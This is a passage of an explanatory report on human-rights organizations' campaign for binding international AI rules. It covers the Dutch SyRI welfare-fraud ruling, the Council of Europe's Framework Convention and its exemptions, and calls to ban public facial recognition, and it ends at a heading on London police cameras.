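# Human-rights organizations and the campaign for binding international rules on AI

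## The legal argument: what human-rights law already requires of AI, and what is missing

Human-rights organizations are campaigning for governments to adopt enforceable international rules on artificial intelligence (AI). They believe much of the necessary law already exists in treaties that states ratified decades before companies sold chatbots or face-recognition cameras. They want states to add detailed rules that apply those treaties to AI and cover the companies that build and sell it. The United Nations human rights office and independent experts who report to the UN largely agree.

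Five organizations recur throughout. Amnesty International, a worldwide membership movement with its secretariat in London, investigates all kinds of human-rights abuses. Human Rights Watch, a research and advocacy group in New York, sends investigators to document abuses and publishes their findings. Access Now, an international non-profit registered in the United States, works on digital rights. European Digital Rights (EDRi), based in Brussels, is a network of European groups that defend privacy and free expression online. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington non-profit with an office in Brussels, works on civil liberties in technology policy. Their main ally inside the UN is the Geneva-based Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), which Volker Türk heads.

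When the groups call for "binding" rules, they mean treaties and statutes. A treaty creates legal duties for the states that ratify it, and a statute creates them for everyone it covers. Ethical principles, most UN resolutions and company pledges create no such duties, though they can influence lawmakers. Even binding rules may go unenforced, because no world authority makes states keep their treaties. Human-rights law therefore has force mainly where national or regional courts apply it.

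### From the treaties to the software

The legal argument starts with two UN covenants of 1966, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights. Kriebitz and Corrigan (2025) explain in *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems* that the covenants oblige states to respect, protect and fulfil the rights they list. To respect a right, a state must not violate it. To protect it, the state must stop others, including companies, from violating it. To fulfil it, the state must take active steps, such as passing laws and setting up bodies to hear complaints, so that people can enjoy the right in practice.

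These duties apply whatever technology is used. A ministry that cuts off a family's benefits on discriminatory grounds breaks the same rule whether a clerk or a computer selected the family. So, the argument goes, the duties cover an AI system from its design to its last day of use. OHCHR had already set out the legal framework for one right, privacy, in its 2021 report on AI, *The right to privacy in the digital age*.

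The first step only partly applies to the two countries with the leading AI developers. The United States has ratified the covenant on civil and political rights but not the one on economic and social rights, and China has done the reverse.

Some rights are absolute, so no emergency justifies torture or slavery. Most of the rights that AI affects, above all privacy, can be limited, and lawyers use a three-part test to judge those limits. A limit must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim such as public safety, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim, which rules out measures that intrude more than the aim justifies.

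### The test at work: SyRI

The best-known case applying the test to an automated system concerned SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or "system risk indication"), a Dutch government tool for finding people likely to be cheating on benefits, allowances or taxes. Two or more public bodies, such as a city council and the tax administration, would ask the minister of social affairs to run a project. A foundation linked their files and replaced names with codes. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property and housing records. The risk model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer ones, and flagged only cases above a preset cut-off. Inspectorate analysts then removed false hits, and the minister sent the remaining names to the requesting bodies as "risk reports", which could stay in a register for two years. The law did not require anyone to tell the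 people concerned.

A coalition of civil-society groups and two writers sued over the Dutch SyRI law in March 2018, and the trade union confederation FNV joined them. The Hague District Court (2020) reviewed the law under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and contains its own version of the three-part test.

For the first part of the test, the judges required a legal basis clear enough for people to adjust their conduct to it. Parliament had written SyRI into law as of 2014. The judges did not decide whether the text was clear enough, because the law failed a later part of the test.

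On the second, both sides agreed that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim. The claimants denied that it created a pressing need for SyRI and argued that the projects had not produced results. The judges rejected this, citing uncontested government figures of 153 million euros in social-security fraud and between half a billion and a billion in welfare fraud. They held that the state did not have to prove beforehand that SyRI worked.

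The law failed the third part of the test. The state kept the risk model and its indicators secret, even from the court, arguing that citizens could otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges could not see how someone named in a risk report would defend themselves against it, or check whether the model treated poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of risk. No independent body examined a project as a whole before it began. Taking these defects together, the court found no fair balance between the aim and the intrusion, and declared that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect.

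The claimants alleged that SyRI used deep learning, the state described it as a "simple decision tree", and the court said it could not check. The court assumed in the state's favour that the system did not yet use deep learning, but still ruled against the SyRI law. This is fairly good evidence that human-rights duties apply whatever the technology.

Philip Alston, then UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, had sent the court an amicus brief, a written opinion from someone who is not a party to the case. In a passage that the American Society of International Law (ASIL) quotes, he warned of threats "in particular for the poorest in society". The Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 elected states, appoints special rapporteurs as unpaid independent experts, each to report on one subject. They can publish findings, write to governments and address courts, but no government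 or judge has to follow their advice.

It is hard to say how much the brief achieved. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, written by the director of the New York University project that helped prepare the brief, credits the union and the UN with turning a conventional privacy suit into a case about surveillance of the poor. The judges noted Alston's support for the argument that SyRI stigmatized poor districts, and they accepted that the system carried a risk of bias. But they did not find that it had discriminated against anyone, and they added that using it only in "problem districts" was not necessarily unlawful in itself.

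Human Rights Watch, in *Dutch Ruling a Victory for Rights of the Poor* (2020), read the judgment as affirming that people who need social security are rights-holders, not suspects. That reading is generous, because the court objected to secrecy and missing safeguards. A government that published its model and added an independent check could in principle try again, and might win. Alston called the ruling a strong precedent for other courts in a UN statement that Scoop carried as *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020). Courts in other countries may find it persuasive, but a first-instance Dutch judgment does not bind them.

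### Where the treaties stop

SyRI was in one respect easy to challenge, because the state ran it. If a bank had used the same model to refuse loans, the claimants could not have sued it under the European Convention, which binds states. They would have needed a national or EU statute that covers banks.

The main international standard for companies is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They say that states have a duty to protect people from abuse by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. The first principle restates treaty law, but the second is an expectation without a treaty behind it. The Council's language reflects this, since in a UN text on new technologies it went no further than "encouraging" states and companies to implement the principles.

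Under the principles, companies should carry out human-rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for the harm their activities do. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, in *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), applied this to firms that buy AI rather than build it. These firms should first list every AI system they use and work out whom each could hurt. They should then prevent or reduce the harm, starting with the most severe, track whether the measures work, and tell the people affected. The clothing retailer H&M, for instance, checks its AI projects against a checklist and reviews each product again after launch.

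Nothing in international law compels a competitor to do the same. The Working Group's examples suggest that enforcement depends heavily on statutes. Spain's national football league received a fine under data-protection rules after it introduced biometric identification in stadiums, allegedly without a data-protection impact assessment. A breach of the Guiding Principles alone would not have led to a fine. The league contested the fine and denied responsibility for processing the data.

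The Working Group is a panel of independent experts with no more power over states than a special rapporteur. It drew on written submissions from more than 75 states, companies, civil-society groups and academics. It counted over 1,000 AI-related standards and more than 50 governance initiatives worldwide, and found that governance had begun to move from voluntary guidelines to binding law. Its main examples were the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses and requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights, and the Framework Convention, the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

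The group was not satisfied with either the treaty or the AI Act. The treaty leaves states wide discretion over private companies. The AI Act lets firms export systems banned inside the EU, and it exempts police and migration authorities from listing their high-risk systems in a public database. The Act's rights assessment sets no clearly defined lines that a deployer must not cross. Lyra Jakulevičienė, who chaired the group, asked for such lines against predictive policing and real-time facial recognition, among other uses, in a statement on ReliefWeb, *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*. The group also found that legislators had often failed to involve civil society meaningfully and had given too little attention to poorer countries.

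Not all governments are moving toward binding law. Türk complained in November 2025 that some were repealing laws that make companies respect rights, according to UN News' *AI misuse and corporate influence present 'clear and present' challenge*.

### What OHCHR says states must do

In July 2025 the UN Human Rights Council adopted the resolution *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* without a vote. The resolution commissioned a study from OHCHR on states' own obligations. OHCHR published the study on 18 June 2026. Most UN work on the subject treats due diligence as a duty of companies, but OHCHR's lawyers argue that states have a due-diligence obligation of their own, and that it long predates AI.

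García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age* traces the reasoning back to two disputes: the Trail Smelter arbitration, over fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged land in the United States, and the Corfu Channel case, over mines in Albanian waters that struck British warships. Both support the principle that a state is responsible for harm from its territory that it knew or should have known about. OHCHR then borrows a stricter version from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, whose 2025 advisory opinion on the climate emergency called for forward-looking risk assessment based on the best available science. Because researchers have documented algorithmic bias and automated errors at length, a government that deploys a biased system cannot claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

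The practical demands begin before a state builds or adopts a system, when it should assess the system's effect on rights together with the people it will affect. If the state cannot adequately assess or reduce the risks of using the system in policing, border control, welfare or the military, it should not deploy the system, or should ban that use. When the state buys a system from a company, the contract should provide for transparency and oversight. OHCHR singles out procurement because many governments have no binding human-rights standards for it.

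According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, OHCHR wants independent audits, monitoring under real conditions and a public register of government AI once the system is running. People should be able to contest an AI-assisted decision and have a human review it. States must also regulate private firms along the whole supply chain, from data brokers to deployers, and, in higher-risk areas, give supervisors the power to investigate and order audits.

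If the Netherlands had followed this sequence, SyRI would have been assessed before it was introduced, not after. The Working Group observed that governments have mostly studied harm only after it occurred. One lesson drawn from the Dutch case was the need for a public register of government algorithms, which opened in 2022.

OHCHR cannot make its interpretation law by publishing it. The Inter-American Court was writing about climate, for states in its own region. Applying the court's reasoning to AI is OHCHR's interpretation, which governments can dispute. García Salamanca also points out that the study proposes no binding way to make an unwilling state comply. The study closes by inviting states to use OHCHR's advisory services.

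### Two objections

Human-rights law can leave engineers unsure what to build. The right to private life sets no tolerable error rate, and two judges can disagree about what is proportionate. The Working Group concedes part of this problem. It found that there was no consensus on what "AI" means, that companies were still at an early stage of identifying their effects on rights, and that public buyers lacked expertise in the technology and in human-rights law.

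The usual reply is that courts and regulators often turn general rights into specific demands, as the court did in the SyRI judgment. A ministry planning a successor to SyRI could draw fairly exact requirements from that judgment: it would have to disclose the indicators or provide a safeguard that makes up for the secrecy, show how the model was validated, and have an independent body review each project's data in advance.

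This objection seems right about procedure but less convincing about numbers. The judges' guidance came six years after the law took effect and set no acceptable rate of false suspicion, so someone still has to write the thresholds. To that extent, the objection helps the campaigners by giving a reason to add detailed rules to the general ones. But it is also a reason not to expect too much from a treaty, because dozens of governments negotiating a text may well produce something as general as the covenants.

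The other objection, raised partly by allies, is that human-rights claims typically involve one person whom a state has wronged, while AI can do a little harm to many people. A small error rate can affect a whole population, or a district can get a bad reputation, without any one resident being able to prove much of a loss. Kriebitz and Corrigan, who want a binding treaty, argue that treating human rights solely as individual rights is too narrow, and that the law should consider collective rights and the entire supply chain. Their white paper promotes a draft "Munich Convention on AI, Data, and Human Rights", to which more than 50 experts contributed.

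OHCHR's answer is to include group harm in due diligence. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the study recommends that states look for systemic, group-based and cumulative harms, especially to communities with a history of marginalization. A duty to prevent harm does not require an identified victim. Existing law is also less focused on individuals than the objection implies. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights protects peoples as well as persons, and most of the plaintiffs in The Hague were organizations challenging legislation that applied to everyone.

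Still, the SyRI case gives the objection some support. The claimants argued that searching only poor districts turns up more irregularities there, which confirms those districts' reputation and hurts even residents the system never flagged. The judges mainly considered a narrower question, whether the model might be biased against the people whose data it processed. The Working Group found a similar limit in the AI Act, which it reads as giving public-interest organizations no right to lodge complaints. The group's proposal to move the burden of proof onto companies and public authorities would help a person who already has a case, but it would not by itself let anyone bring one on behalf of a neighbourhood.

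## The Council of Europe treaty: what the groups asked for and what they got

The campaign has come closest to binding international law on AI through the Council of Europe, a human-rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. On 17 May 2024, the Council of Europe adopted a Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in Vilnius that September. States outside Europe can join. Human-rights groups had wanted the treaty to bind companies as firmly as governments and to make no general exception for national security, but it binds companies less firmly and includes such an exception. As of autumn 2026, it had not entered into force.

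### Who wrote it

A preparatory committee studied the idea of a treaty from 2019 to 2021 and recommended a binding instrument. A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence then negotiated the text over ten meetings between April 2022 and March 2024, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*. The 46 member states could vote. Eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico, took part as observers, and the European Commission spoke for the EU. China, India and Russia did not take part.

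The Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report on the treaty counts 68 civil-society and industry representatives among the observers, but their access was limited. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reconstructed the talks from seven interviews, including two with members of the committee's bureau and one with a civil-society participant. Governments kept these representatives out of the drafting group and classified its documents, so their organizations could not consult their own members about them. The representatives could comment on the drafts that the committee circulated, but they had little time to do so and often repeated their comments aloud in plenary meetings to make sure that someone had registered them.

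Officials argued that a closed drafting group would be faster and more candid, since negotiating positions had been leaking. The Commission at first favoured open drafting but gave way when some EU governments sided with the United States and Britain. Hoxtell concludes that excluding civil society groups went against the committee's terms of reference, which called for their meaningful participation. Closing the drafting group did not stop the leaks. CADE's *Council of Europe* (2024) records that the journalist Luca Bertuzzi published the final draft in March 2024, before the Council of Europe had released it.

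The same rules excluded companies, which seem to have minded less. Meta, Microsoft and IBM had taken part, but industry attendance fell considerably after the committee released a working draft in July 2023. American firms expected no new duties from the treaty, and European ones would have to comply with the EU's AI Act in any case.

### Companies

In early 2024, with one negotiating session left, about 100 organizations signed an open letter to the negotiators. The signatories demanded that the treaty cover the public and private sectors equally and contain no blanket exemptions for national security and defence. They included Access Now, EDRi, the European Broadcasting Union and a federation of soldiers' trade unions. The copy in *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which works on the legal freedoms of civil-society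 groups, is dated 5 March.

Amnesty International's *Recommendations to the Parliamentary Assembly and Committee of Ministers* (2024), a much longer submission dated 11 April, makes both demands, although Amnesty is not listed as a signatory. The negotiators had finished by then, and only the Council of Europe's political bodies could still have changed the text. They made no changes that met Amnesty's objections. Every provision that Amnesty criticized by number remains, under the same number, in the treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) published.

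The negotiators had argued over whether the treaty should cover private companies by default. The European Commission wanted it to cover them unless a state opted out. The United States, backed by Britain, Canada and Japan, would accept binding rules only for public authorities and firms working for them, and wanted states to opt in to anything more. Congress had passed no AI statute regulating private companies, so the Biden administration could not promise to regulate them.

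Article 3(1) mostly follows the American position. Under subparagraph (a), every party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. This covers a software firm that runs a system for detecting benefits fraud for a ministry. Under subparagraph (b), each party must "address" the risks from all other private activity and, when it signs or ratifies, declare how it will do so. It can apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures".

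The second option could require very little of a state. According to the explanatory report, the state need not pass any legislation and may rely on "administrative and voluntary measures". If a bank uses a model to refuse loans, for example, a rejected applicant in a state that chose the first option should have a way to complain, and enough information to contest the decision if it significantly affects their rights. A government that chose the second option might rely on an industry code of conduct instead. It would have to show that the code serves the treaty's purpose, but the treaty creates no court that could rule against it.

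The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of members of national parliaments, sided with the campaigners on this point. It must give an opinion on a draft treaty but cannot amend it. Its rapporteur, the Icelandic member Ævarsdóttir (2024), welcomed the draft but recalled that the Assembly had always wanted private actors covered. The Assembly's opinion, as quoted in CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, regretted that the draft "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". DataGuidance's *CoE Parliamentary Assembly issues opinion on draft AI convention* (2024) adds that the Assembly asked member states to choose full application to private actors when they ratify. But the Assembly approved the draft unanimously on 18 April, as Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour* reported, and the treaty that ministers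 adopted a month later still left that choice to states.

### National security and defence

Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to AI activities that protect its national security interests. Amnesty had asked for a case-by-case assessment under the three-part test instead. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption and notes that it covers any kind of body doing the work, including a company supplying an intelligence service.

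The groups did win a qualification to the exemption, which comes "with the understanding" that security activities respect international law, including human-rights law. Hoxtell credits civil society with that wording. The explanatory report states that such activities must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. It also states that the treaty covers ordinary policing when national security is not at stake, and the civilian uses of systems that also have security uses.

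So a person wrongly flagged by an intelligence agency's software keeps their existing rights, including, in Europe, the right to go to the European Court of Human Rights. They do not gain the treaty's additional safeguards of documentation, risk assessment, a complaints route and independent oversight. These are the safeguards someone under secret surveillance is most likely to need, because they cannot easily gather evidence themselves. The article also sets no test for what counts as a national security interest, so in practice the government concerned makes the first judgment.

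The treaty does not cover defence. Amnesty wanted it to prohibit both weapons that operate without meaningful human control and all systems that use sensors to target people. These bans probably never had much chance, because the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes national defence from the organization's remit. The drafters took the treaty's defence exemption from that statute.

### Bans, remedies and supervision

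Amnesty asked for explicit bans on public facial recognition, social scoring, predictive policing, emotion recognition, biometric categorization and the risk-profiling of migrants. Article 16(4) only requires each party to assess the need for "a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that made this assessment and decided to ban nothing would have complied.

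The text is stronger on remedies. Article 14 requires states to make effective remedies available for human-rights violations that result from AI. States must ensure that systems which could significantly affect rights are documented, that people have enough information to contest decisions based on those systems, and that people can complain to an authority. Amnesty welcomed this as a first step but objected to the conditions. Affected people receive the documentation only "where appropriate and applicable", and each state decides what counts as a significant effect.

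Those conditions would have mattered in the SyRI case. Article 14 would have required the Dutch state to document SyRI and give the records to authorized bodies, which would have been an improvement. But the state might still have withheld the indicators from the people it flagged, because the explanatory report allows exceptions for public order, security and "other important public interests".

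Several of Amnesty's more technical demands fared no better.

| What Amnesty asked for | What the treaty provides |
|---|---|
| Cover research and development | Article 3(3) leaves out systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with rights |
| Bind every level of government | Local authorities count as public authorities, but Article 33 lets a federal state bind only its central government and encourage its regions to follow |
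| A public register of AI systems | No register |
| Due diligence by companies, and published impact assessments by users of AI | Article 16 requires states to have measures for assessing and reducing risk, with no duty to publish |
| A right for public-interest organizations to bring cases | Not in the treaty; the explanatory report mentions such complaints as a possibility where national law allows them |
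| A ban on exporting systems incompatible with human rights | No export rule |

Hoxtell counts the assessment duty in Article 16 as a gain for civil society, even though it applies to states rather than directly to companies.

Supervision is mostly national. Each party must have an independent body to oversee compliance, although the explanatory report allows oversight units "embedded within particular government bodies". Internationally, the parties will meet in a Conference of the Parties, which has no fixed schedule. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining, and the conference can recommend action but not order it. States are to settle disputes by negotiation. Individuals cannot bring complaints under the treaty to an international body, though Hoxtell expects the European Court of Human Rights to draw on the treaty when interpreting the European Convention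 on Human Rights.

### Was the compromise worth it?

The negotiators argue that a stricter treaty would have had fewer members. Many EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, thought wide participation mattered more than an ambitious text. They could accept a weaker treaty because the AI Act would bind their own companies whatever the treaty required. A weak treaty that included the United States might spread common standards further than a strong one confined to Europe. There was a precedent in the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which now has 76 parties, many of them outside Europe.

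The national-security exemption, which this argument does not explain, was a concession to Europeans. According to Hoxtell's interviewees, American officials wanted the treaty to cover security uses, partly so that governments that abuse such powers could not join without accepting limits on them. The Commission could not agree because EU governments regard national security as their own business and had given it no mandate to negotiate on the subject.

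The argument is stronger for companies, because the US government had said plainly that it would not sign otherwise, and it signed on the first day. Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay also signed. But by late October 2026 none of the five had ratified the treaty, so its obligations did not bind them. One government participant in the talks told Hoxtell that the Trump administration was highly unlikely to ratify it.

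So far, events support the campaigners' argument. Governments weakened the rules on companies to bring in countries that have not yet accepted any obligation, and the only party to the treaty is the EU, which had wanted stricter rules. But two years is a short time for a treaty. The Council of Europe's data-protection convention opened in January 1981 and did not enter into force until 1985, and nine countries outside the organization later ratified it. It is also hard to know whether a stricter text would have done better. The EU would presumably have ratified it, but Britain might not even have signed.

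### One party, three declarations

The treaty will enter into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which begins once five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) lists 21 signatures and names the EU, which ratified on 15 May 2026, as the first party. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed no change as of 23 October.

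Some websites misreport the treaty's ratification. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), for example, announced that the treaty would take effect on 1 November 2025 after ratifications by Britain, France and Norway, among others. None of those three countries had ratified it a year later, and France has not signed in its own name.

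The EU's ratification counts towards the five the treaty needs to enter into force, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. No EU country has signed separately, so in practice those three must come from the 15 non-EU members that have signed, such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

Only three signatories had filed declarations on companies by October 2026. Norway declared in one sentence that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors. This is what the open letter asked for, though Norway has yet to ratify the treaty. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without naming any. The EU declared that it will implement the AI Act to apply the obligations to private actors that market or use AI systems within the Union.

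The EU's declaration is more demanding than Ukraine's because it relies on the AI Act, a detailed statute with fines. But it also has the Act's gaps. It covers only systems placed on the market or used inside the Union, so it leaves out the exports that Amnesty wanted to stop. The Act also exempts national security, according to the recitals to the EU's ratification decision in the version on EU Monitor. The European Parliament nevertheless consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

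### The digital omnibus

While the EU was preparing to ratify the treaty, it was also loosening the law it would use to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the AI Act, data-protection law and other digital legislation. The main change to the AI Act was to delay the duties for high-risk systems, a category that includes many tools used in hiring, welfare and policing. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the amendments moved that date to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

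The Commission argued for the delay on the grounds that companies could not comply before the technical standards were ready. EDRi, Amnesty and other groups campaigned against the package as a rollback of digital rights. They objected that people would go longer without protection from systems already in use, and that reopening the Act so soon would invite further cuts. They also opposed a proposal to let companies skip registering systems they had themselves judged not to be high-risk. Legislators kept a registration duty but accepted the delay.

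The delay breaches no treaty obligation while the Framework Convention is not in force. But with four more ratifications by the end of 2026, the treaty could bind the EU from April 2027, eight months before most of the high-risk rules apply. The EU could answer that data-protection and equality law already cover some of what the treaty requires. Its declaration allows for this argument by mentioning "other relevant Union acquis", meaning the rest of EU law.

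The EU has tied its treaty commitment to the AI Act, which it can amend by ordinary legislation. In the longer term, weakening the Act would also weaken the EU's means of complying with the treaty, and the treaty's language is so general that opponents would struggle to say when the EU had fallen below the minimum. Campaigners had hoped that an international treaty would set a minimum standard for national and EU law, but the protection this treaty requires from companies depends mostly on those same laws.

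### Ratify it or stress the flaws?

The groups that signed the open letter have since disagreed about what to do with the treaty. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a Washington research and advocacy group, urges governments to ratify it. Global Partners Digital's *The world's first treaty on AI* (2024) called the draft "a significant step forward" only weeks after the organization had signed the letter. ECNL has been much less favourable. When the treaty opened for signature, ECNL legal expert Francesca Fanucci told Reuters that the obligations were so broad and full of caveats that it was doubtful whether anyone could enforce them.

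The groups disagree less about the treaty's text than about what governments will do with it. Supporters of ratification can point out that the first parties will write the rules of the Conference of the Parties, including how much access civil society gets and how much states must disclose, and that a party can strengthen its declaration on companies at any time. Sceptics can reply that a party can weaken its declaration just as easily, and that because states may "adopt or maintain" measures, a government can ratify the treaty, change nothing at home and claim to have regulated AI.

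The EU's ratification partly supports the sceptics, since the EU is relying on the AI Act, which it already had. Ratification could matter more in a country without a similar law, if its government chose to apply the treaty fully to companies, as the Parliamentary Assembly recommended. Switzerland, which discussed its route to ratification at a conference in Zurich in September 2026, had not yet declared which option it would take.

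## Calls for bans: biometric mass surveillance and, since 2026, some generative AI

The Council of Europe's treaty leaves each government to decide whether to ban any use of AI. Human-rights groups have sought bans more directly, through open letters, national campaigns and the EU's AI Act. Since 2021 their main target has been the use of cameras to recognize people in public. In May 2026 Amnesty also called for a ban on some generative AI, which produces text or images.

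### One-to-one and one-to-many

Face-recognition software converts a picture of a face into a numerical template and scores how closely it resembles a stored one. A score above a chosen threshold counts as a match, so a match is only probable. When someone unlocks a phone or walks through a passport gate, the software makes a one-to-one comparison to check that the person is who they claim to be. A police camera in a shopping street is used for one-to-many comparisons, in which the software checks a template of every passer-by's face against a watchlist of wanted people. Police can do this live or with recorded footage.

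The groups want to ban one-to-many searches in places open to the public, whether the software identifies people by their faces, voices or the way they walk. They would allow most one-to-one checks, but they warn that a government could reuse a central database built for identity checks to search for people.

### The 2021 letter

Access Now, Amnesty, EDRi and Human Rights Watch drafted an open letter with India's Internet Freedom Foundation and the Brazilian consumer institute IDEC, and published it on 7 June 2021. Access Now counted over 175 signatories at launch, including individual activists and researchers. By that December, it claimed more than 200 on the sign-on page, *Ban Biometric Surveillance*. CDT does not appear on the page's list.

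In the text Amnesty International published, the signatories asked governments to stop public authorities and companies from using these systems for surveillance in stations, schools, workplaces, stadiums and other places people cannot easily avoid. They also asked governments to stop funding and buying the systems, keep their results out of criminal trials, and compensate people harmed by them. They asked companies to stop making and selling the systems, delete illegitimately obtained biometric data and models built on it, and disclose their public contracts. They asked investors to carry out human-rights due diligence and press the companies they fund to stop. Access Now noted that Amazon, Microsoft and IBM had already backed away from selling face recognition to police.

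The signatories claimed that "no technical or legal safeguards could ever fully eliminate the threat". Their main reasons were that companies and governments usually build the face databases without the consent of the people in them, and that some people will avoid protests and meetings if the authorities can instantly identify anyone in a public place. They said some will stay away even if they only suspect that a camera is running.

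Full elimination of a threat is a demanding standard. Human-rights law allows phone taps under a warrant even though safeguards do not fully eliminate their abuse. But a phone tap starts with a suspect, while a street camera has to scan everyone to find one. The letter is weaker on benefits, because its signatories asserted that harm to rights would always vastly outweigh any gain in public safety but did not estimate that gain.

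### Later campaigns

Two longer campaigns made this demand in particular places. Reclaim Your Face, which EDRi and its members ran, tried to collect the million signatures that oblige the European Commission to consider a proposal, but fell far short. Amnesty's Ban the Scan has covered New York, Hyderabad and the occupied Palestinian territories.

In 2023 EDRi and the British group Big Brother Watch coordinated a shorter global statement. Statewatch's *Global call to stop facial recognition surveillance* reports that more than 110 organizations and 60 individuals backed it, while epicenter.works' *Global statement* lists 120 organizations. The signatories called on police, other authorities and companies to immediately stop using face recognition for surveillance in public places, and to stop using it on people in migration or asylum settings. Some signatories thought the technology was incompatible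 with human rights. Others objected that it lacked a clear legal basis, evidence that it worked or a democratic mandate. People with different views could sign the same statement, but a government could meet several of these objections by passing a law.

Amnesty has kept to the stricter position. It explained why in *Impact of Digital and AI-Assisted Surveillance on Assembly and Association Rights*, a submission to the UN special rapporteur on freedom of assembly, published in November 2025. Amnesty wants a moratorium on all spyware until safeguards exist. It wants a permanent ban on spyware that takes everything on a phone by default or that outsiders cannot audit, because no rule could make its use proportionate. It also wants a permanent ban on one-to-many face recognition, because the technology is "built upon mass surveillance".

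The argument is easier to check for spyware, because an engineer can test whether a tool limits and logs the data it collects. For face recognition, the argument depends on a legal judgement about whether scanning a whole crowd, even briefly, can ever be proportionate.

### A ban or a moratorium

The 2021 signatories had urged the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) to condemn biometric surveillance. That September, OHCHR recommended that states impose a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public places, at least until the authorities could show that they complied with privacy and data-protection standards and that the systems had no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory effects. States would also have to carry out five recommendations from an earlier report on protests, including due diligence and independent oversight. OHCHR repeated the call in 2022, according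 to Biometric Update's *UN human rights office warns biometrics and digital ID among surveillance tools*.

A ban would end only if legislators repealed it. The groups had considered and rejected a moratorium. They accepted that a pause would allow time to gather evidence, but thought it was already clear that the evidence would support a ban. OHCHR reserves bans for uses that cannot comply with human-rights law, such as social scoring by governments.

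The two demands could have the same result in practice. If scanning a crowd is never proportionate, no authority can meet OHCHR's conditions and the moratorium never ends. But OHCHR would let a government try to show that it meets the conditions, while the groups expect governments to claim too easily that they do.

### What European law now forbids

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a complete ban on live biometric identification in public. EU governments wanted exceptions for the police, and the final AI Act contains them. Since February 2025 it has prohibited police from using live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, except where strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

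- finding specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding suspects in 16 listed kinds of serious crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A country must pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions. The police must then get approval from a court or an independent authority for each use, although in an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours.

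The ban leaves out much of what the groups asked for. It applies only to law enforcement, so a supermarket that scans its customers is subject mainly to data-protection law. It also covers only live searches. Police who search recorded footage later are using a "high-risk" system, which the Act regulates but does not prohibit. The digital omnibus has delayed the rules for those systems until December 2027. The groups did get a ban on building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras.

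Amnesty and other organizations titled their joint statement *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights*. The Act does fall short of what they wanted, but it restricts police forces that previously faced no restrictions. The risk is that governments will use the exceptions as a template for laws permitting a practice they had not previously authorized.

A 2025 change to Hungarian law shows why the distinction between live and later searches matters. It lets police use face recognition on people at banned Pride marches. Attending a march is not one of the 16 kinds of crime, so the Act would forbid police from scanning the crowd live to identify those attending. If police filmed the march and searched the footage the next day, they could argue that only the weaker rules applied. EDRi called on the Commission to uphold the Act in Hungary.

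The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar use in *Glukhin v. Russia*. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained activist. Police found pictures of the protest online, identified him, and arrested him in the metro a few days later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a demonstration. Because the Russian government did not explain how officers had found him, the European Court inferred that they had used face recognition.

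In July 2023 the court ruled that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. It called the technology highly intrusive and said that using it against a peaceful protester was incompatible with a democratic society governed by the rule of law. The judges did not rule out face recognition for fighting crime, but they required detailed rules and strong safeguards, especially for live use. Their position is closer to OHCHR's than to that of the human-rights groups.

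The judgment probably did little for protesters in Russia, which had already left the European Convention. It matters more as a precedent in countries that remain in the Convention, including Britain, where the AI Act does not apply.

### Police cameras in London

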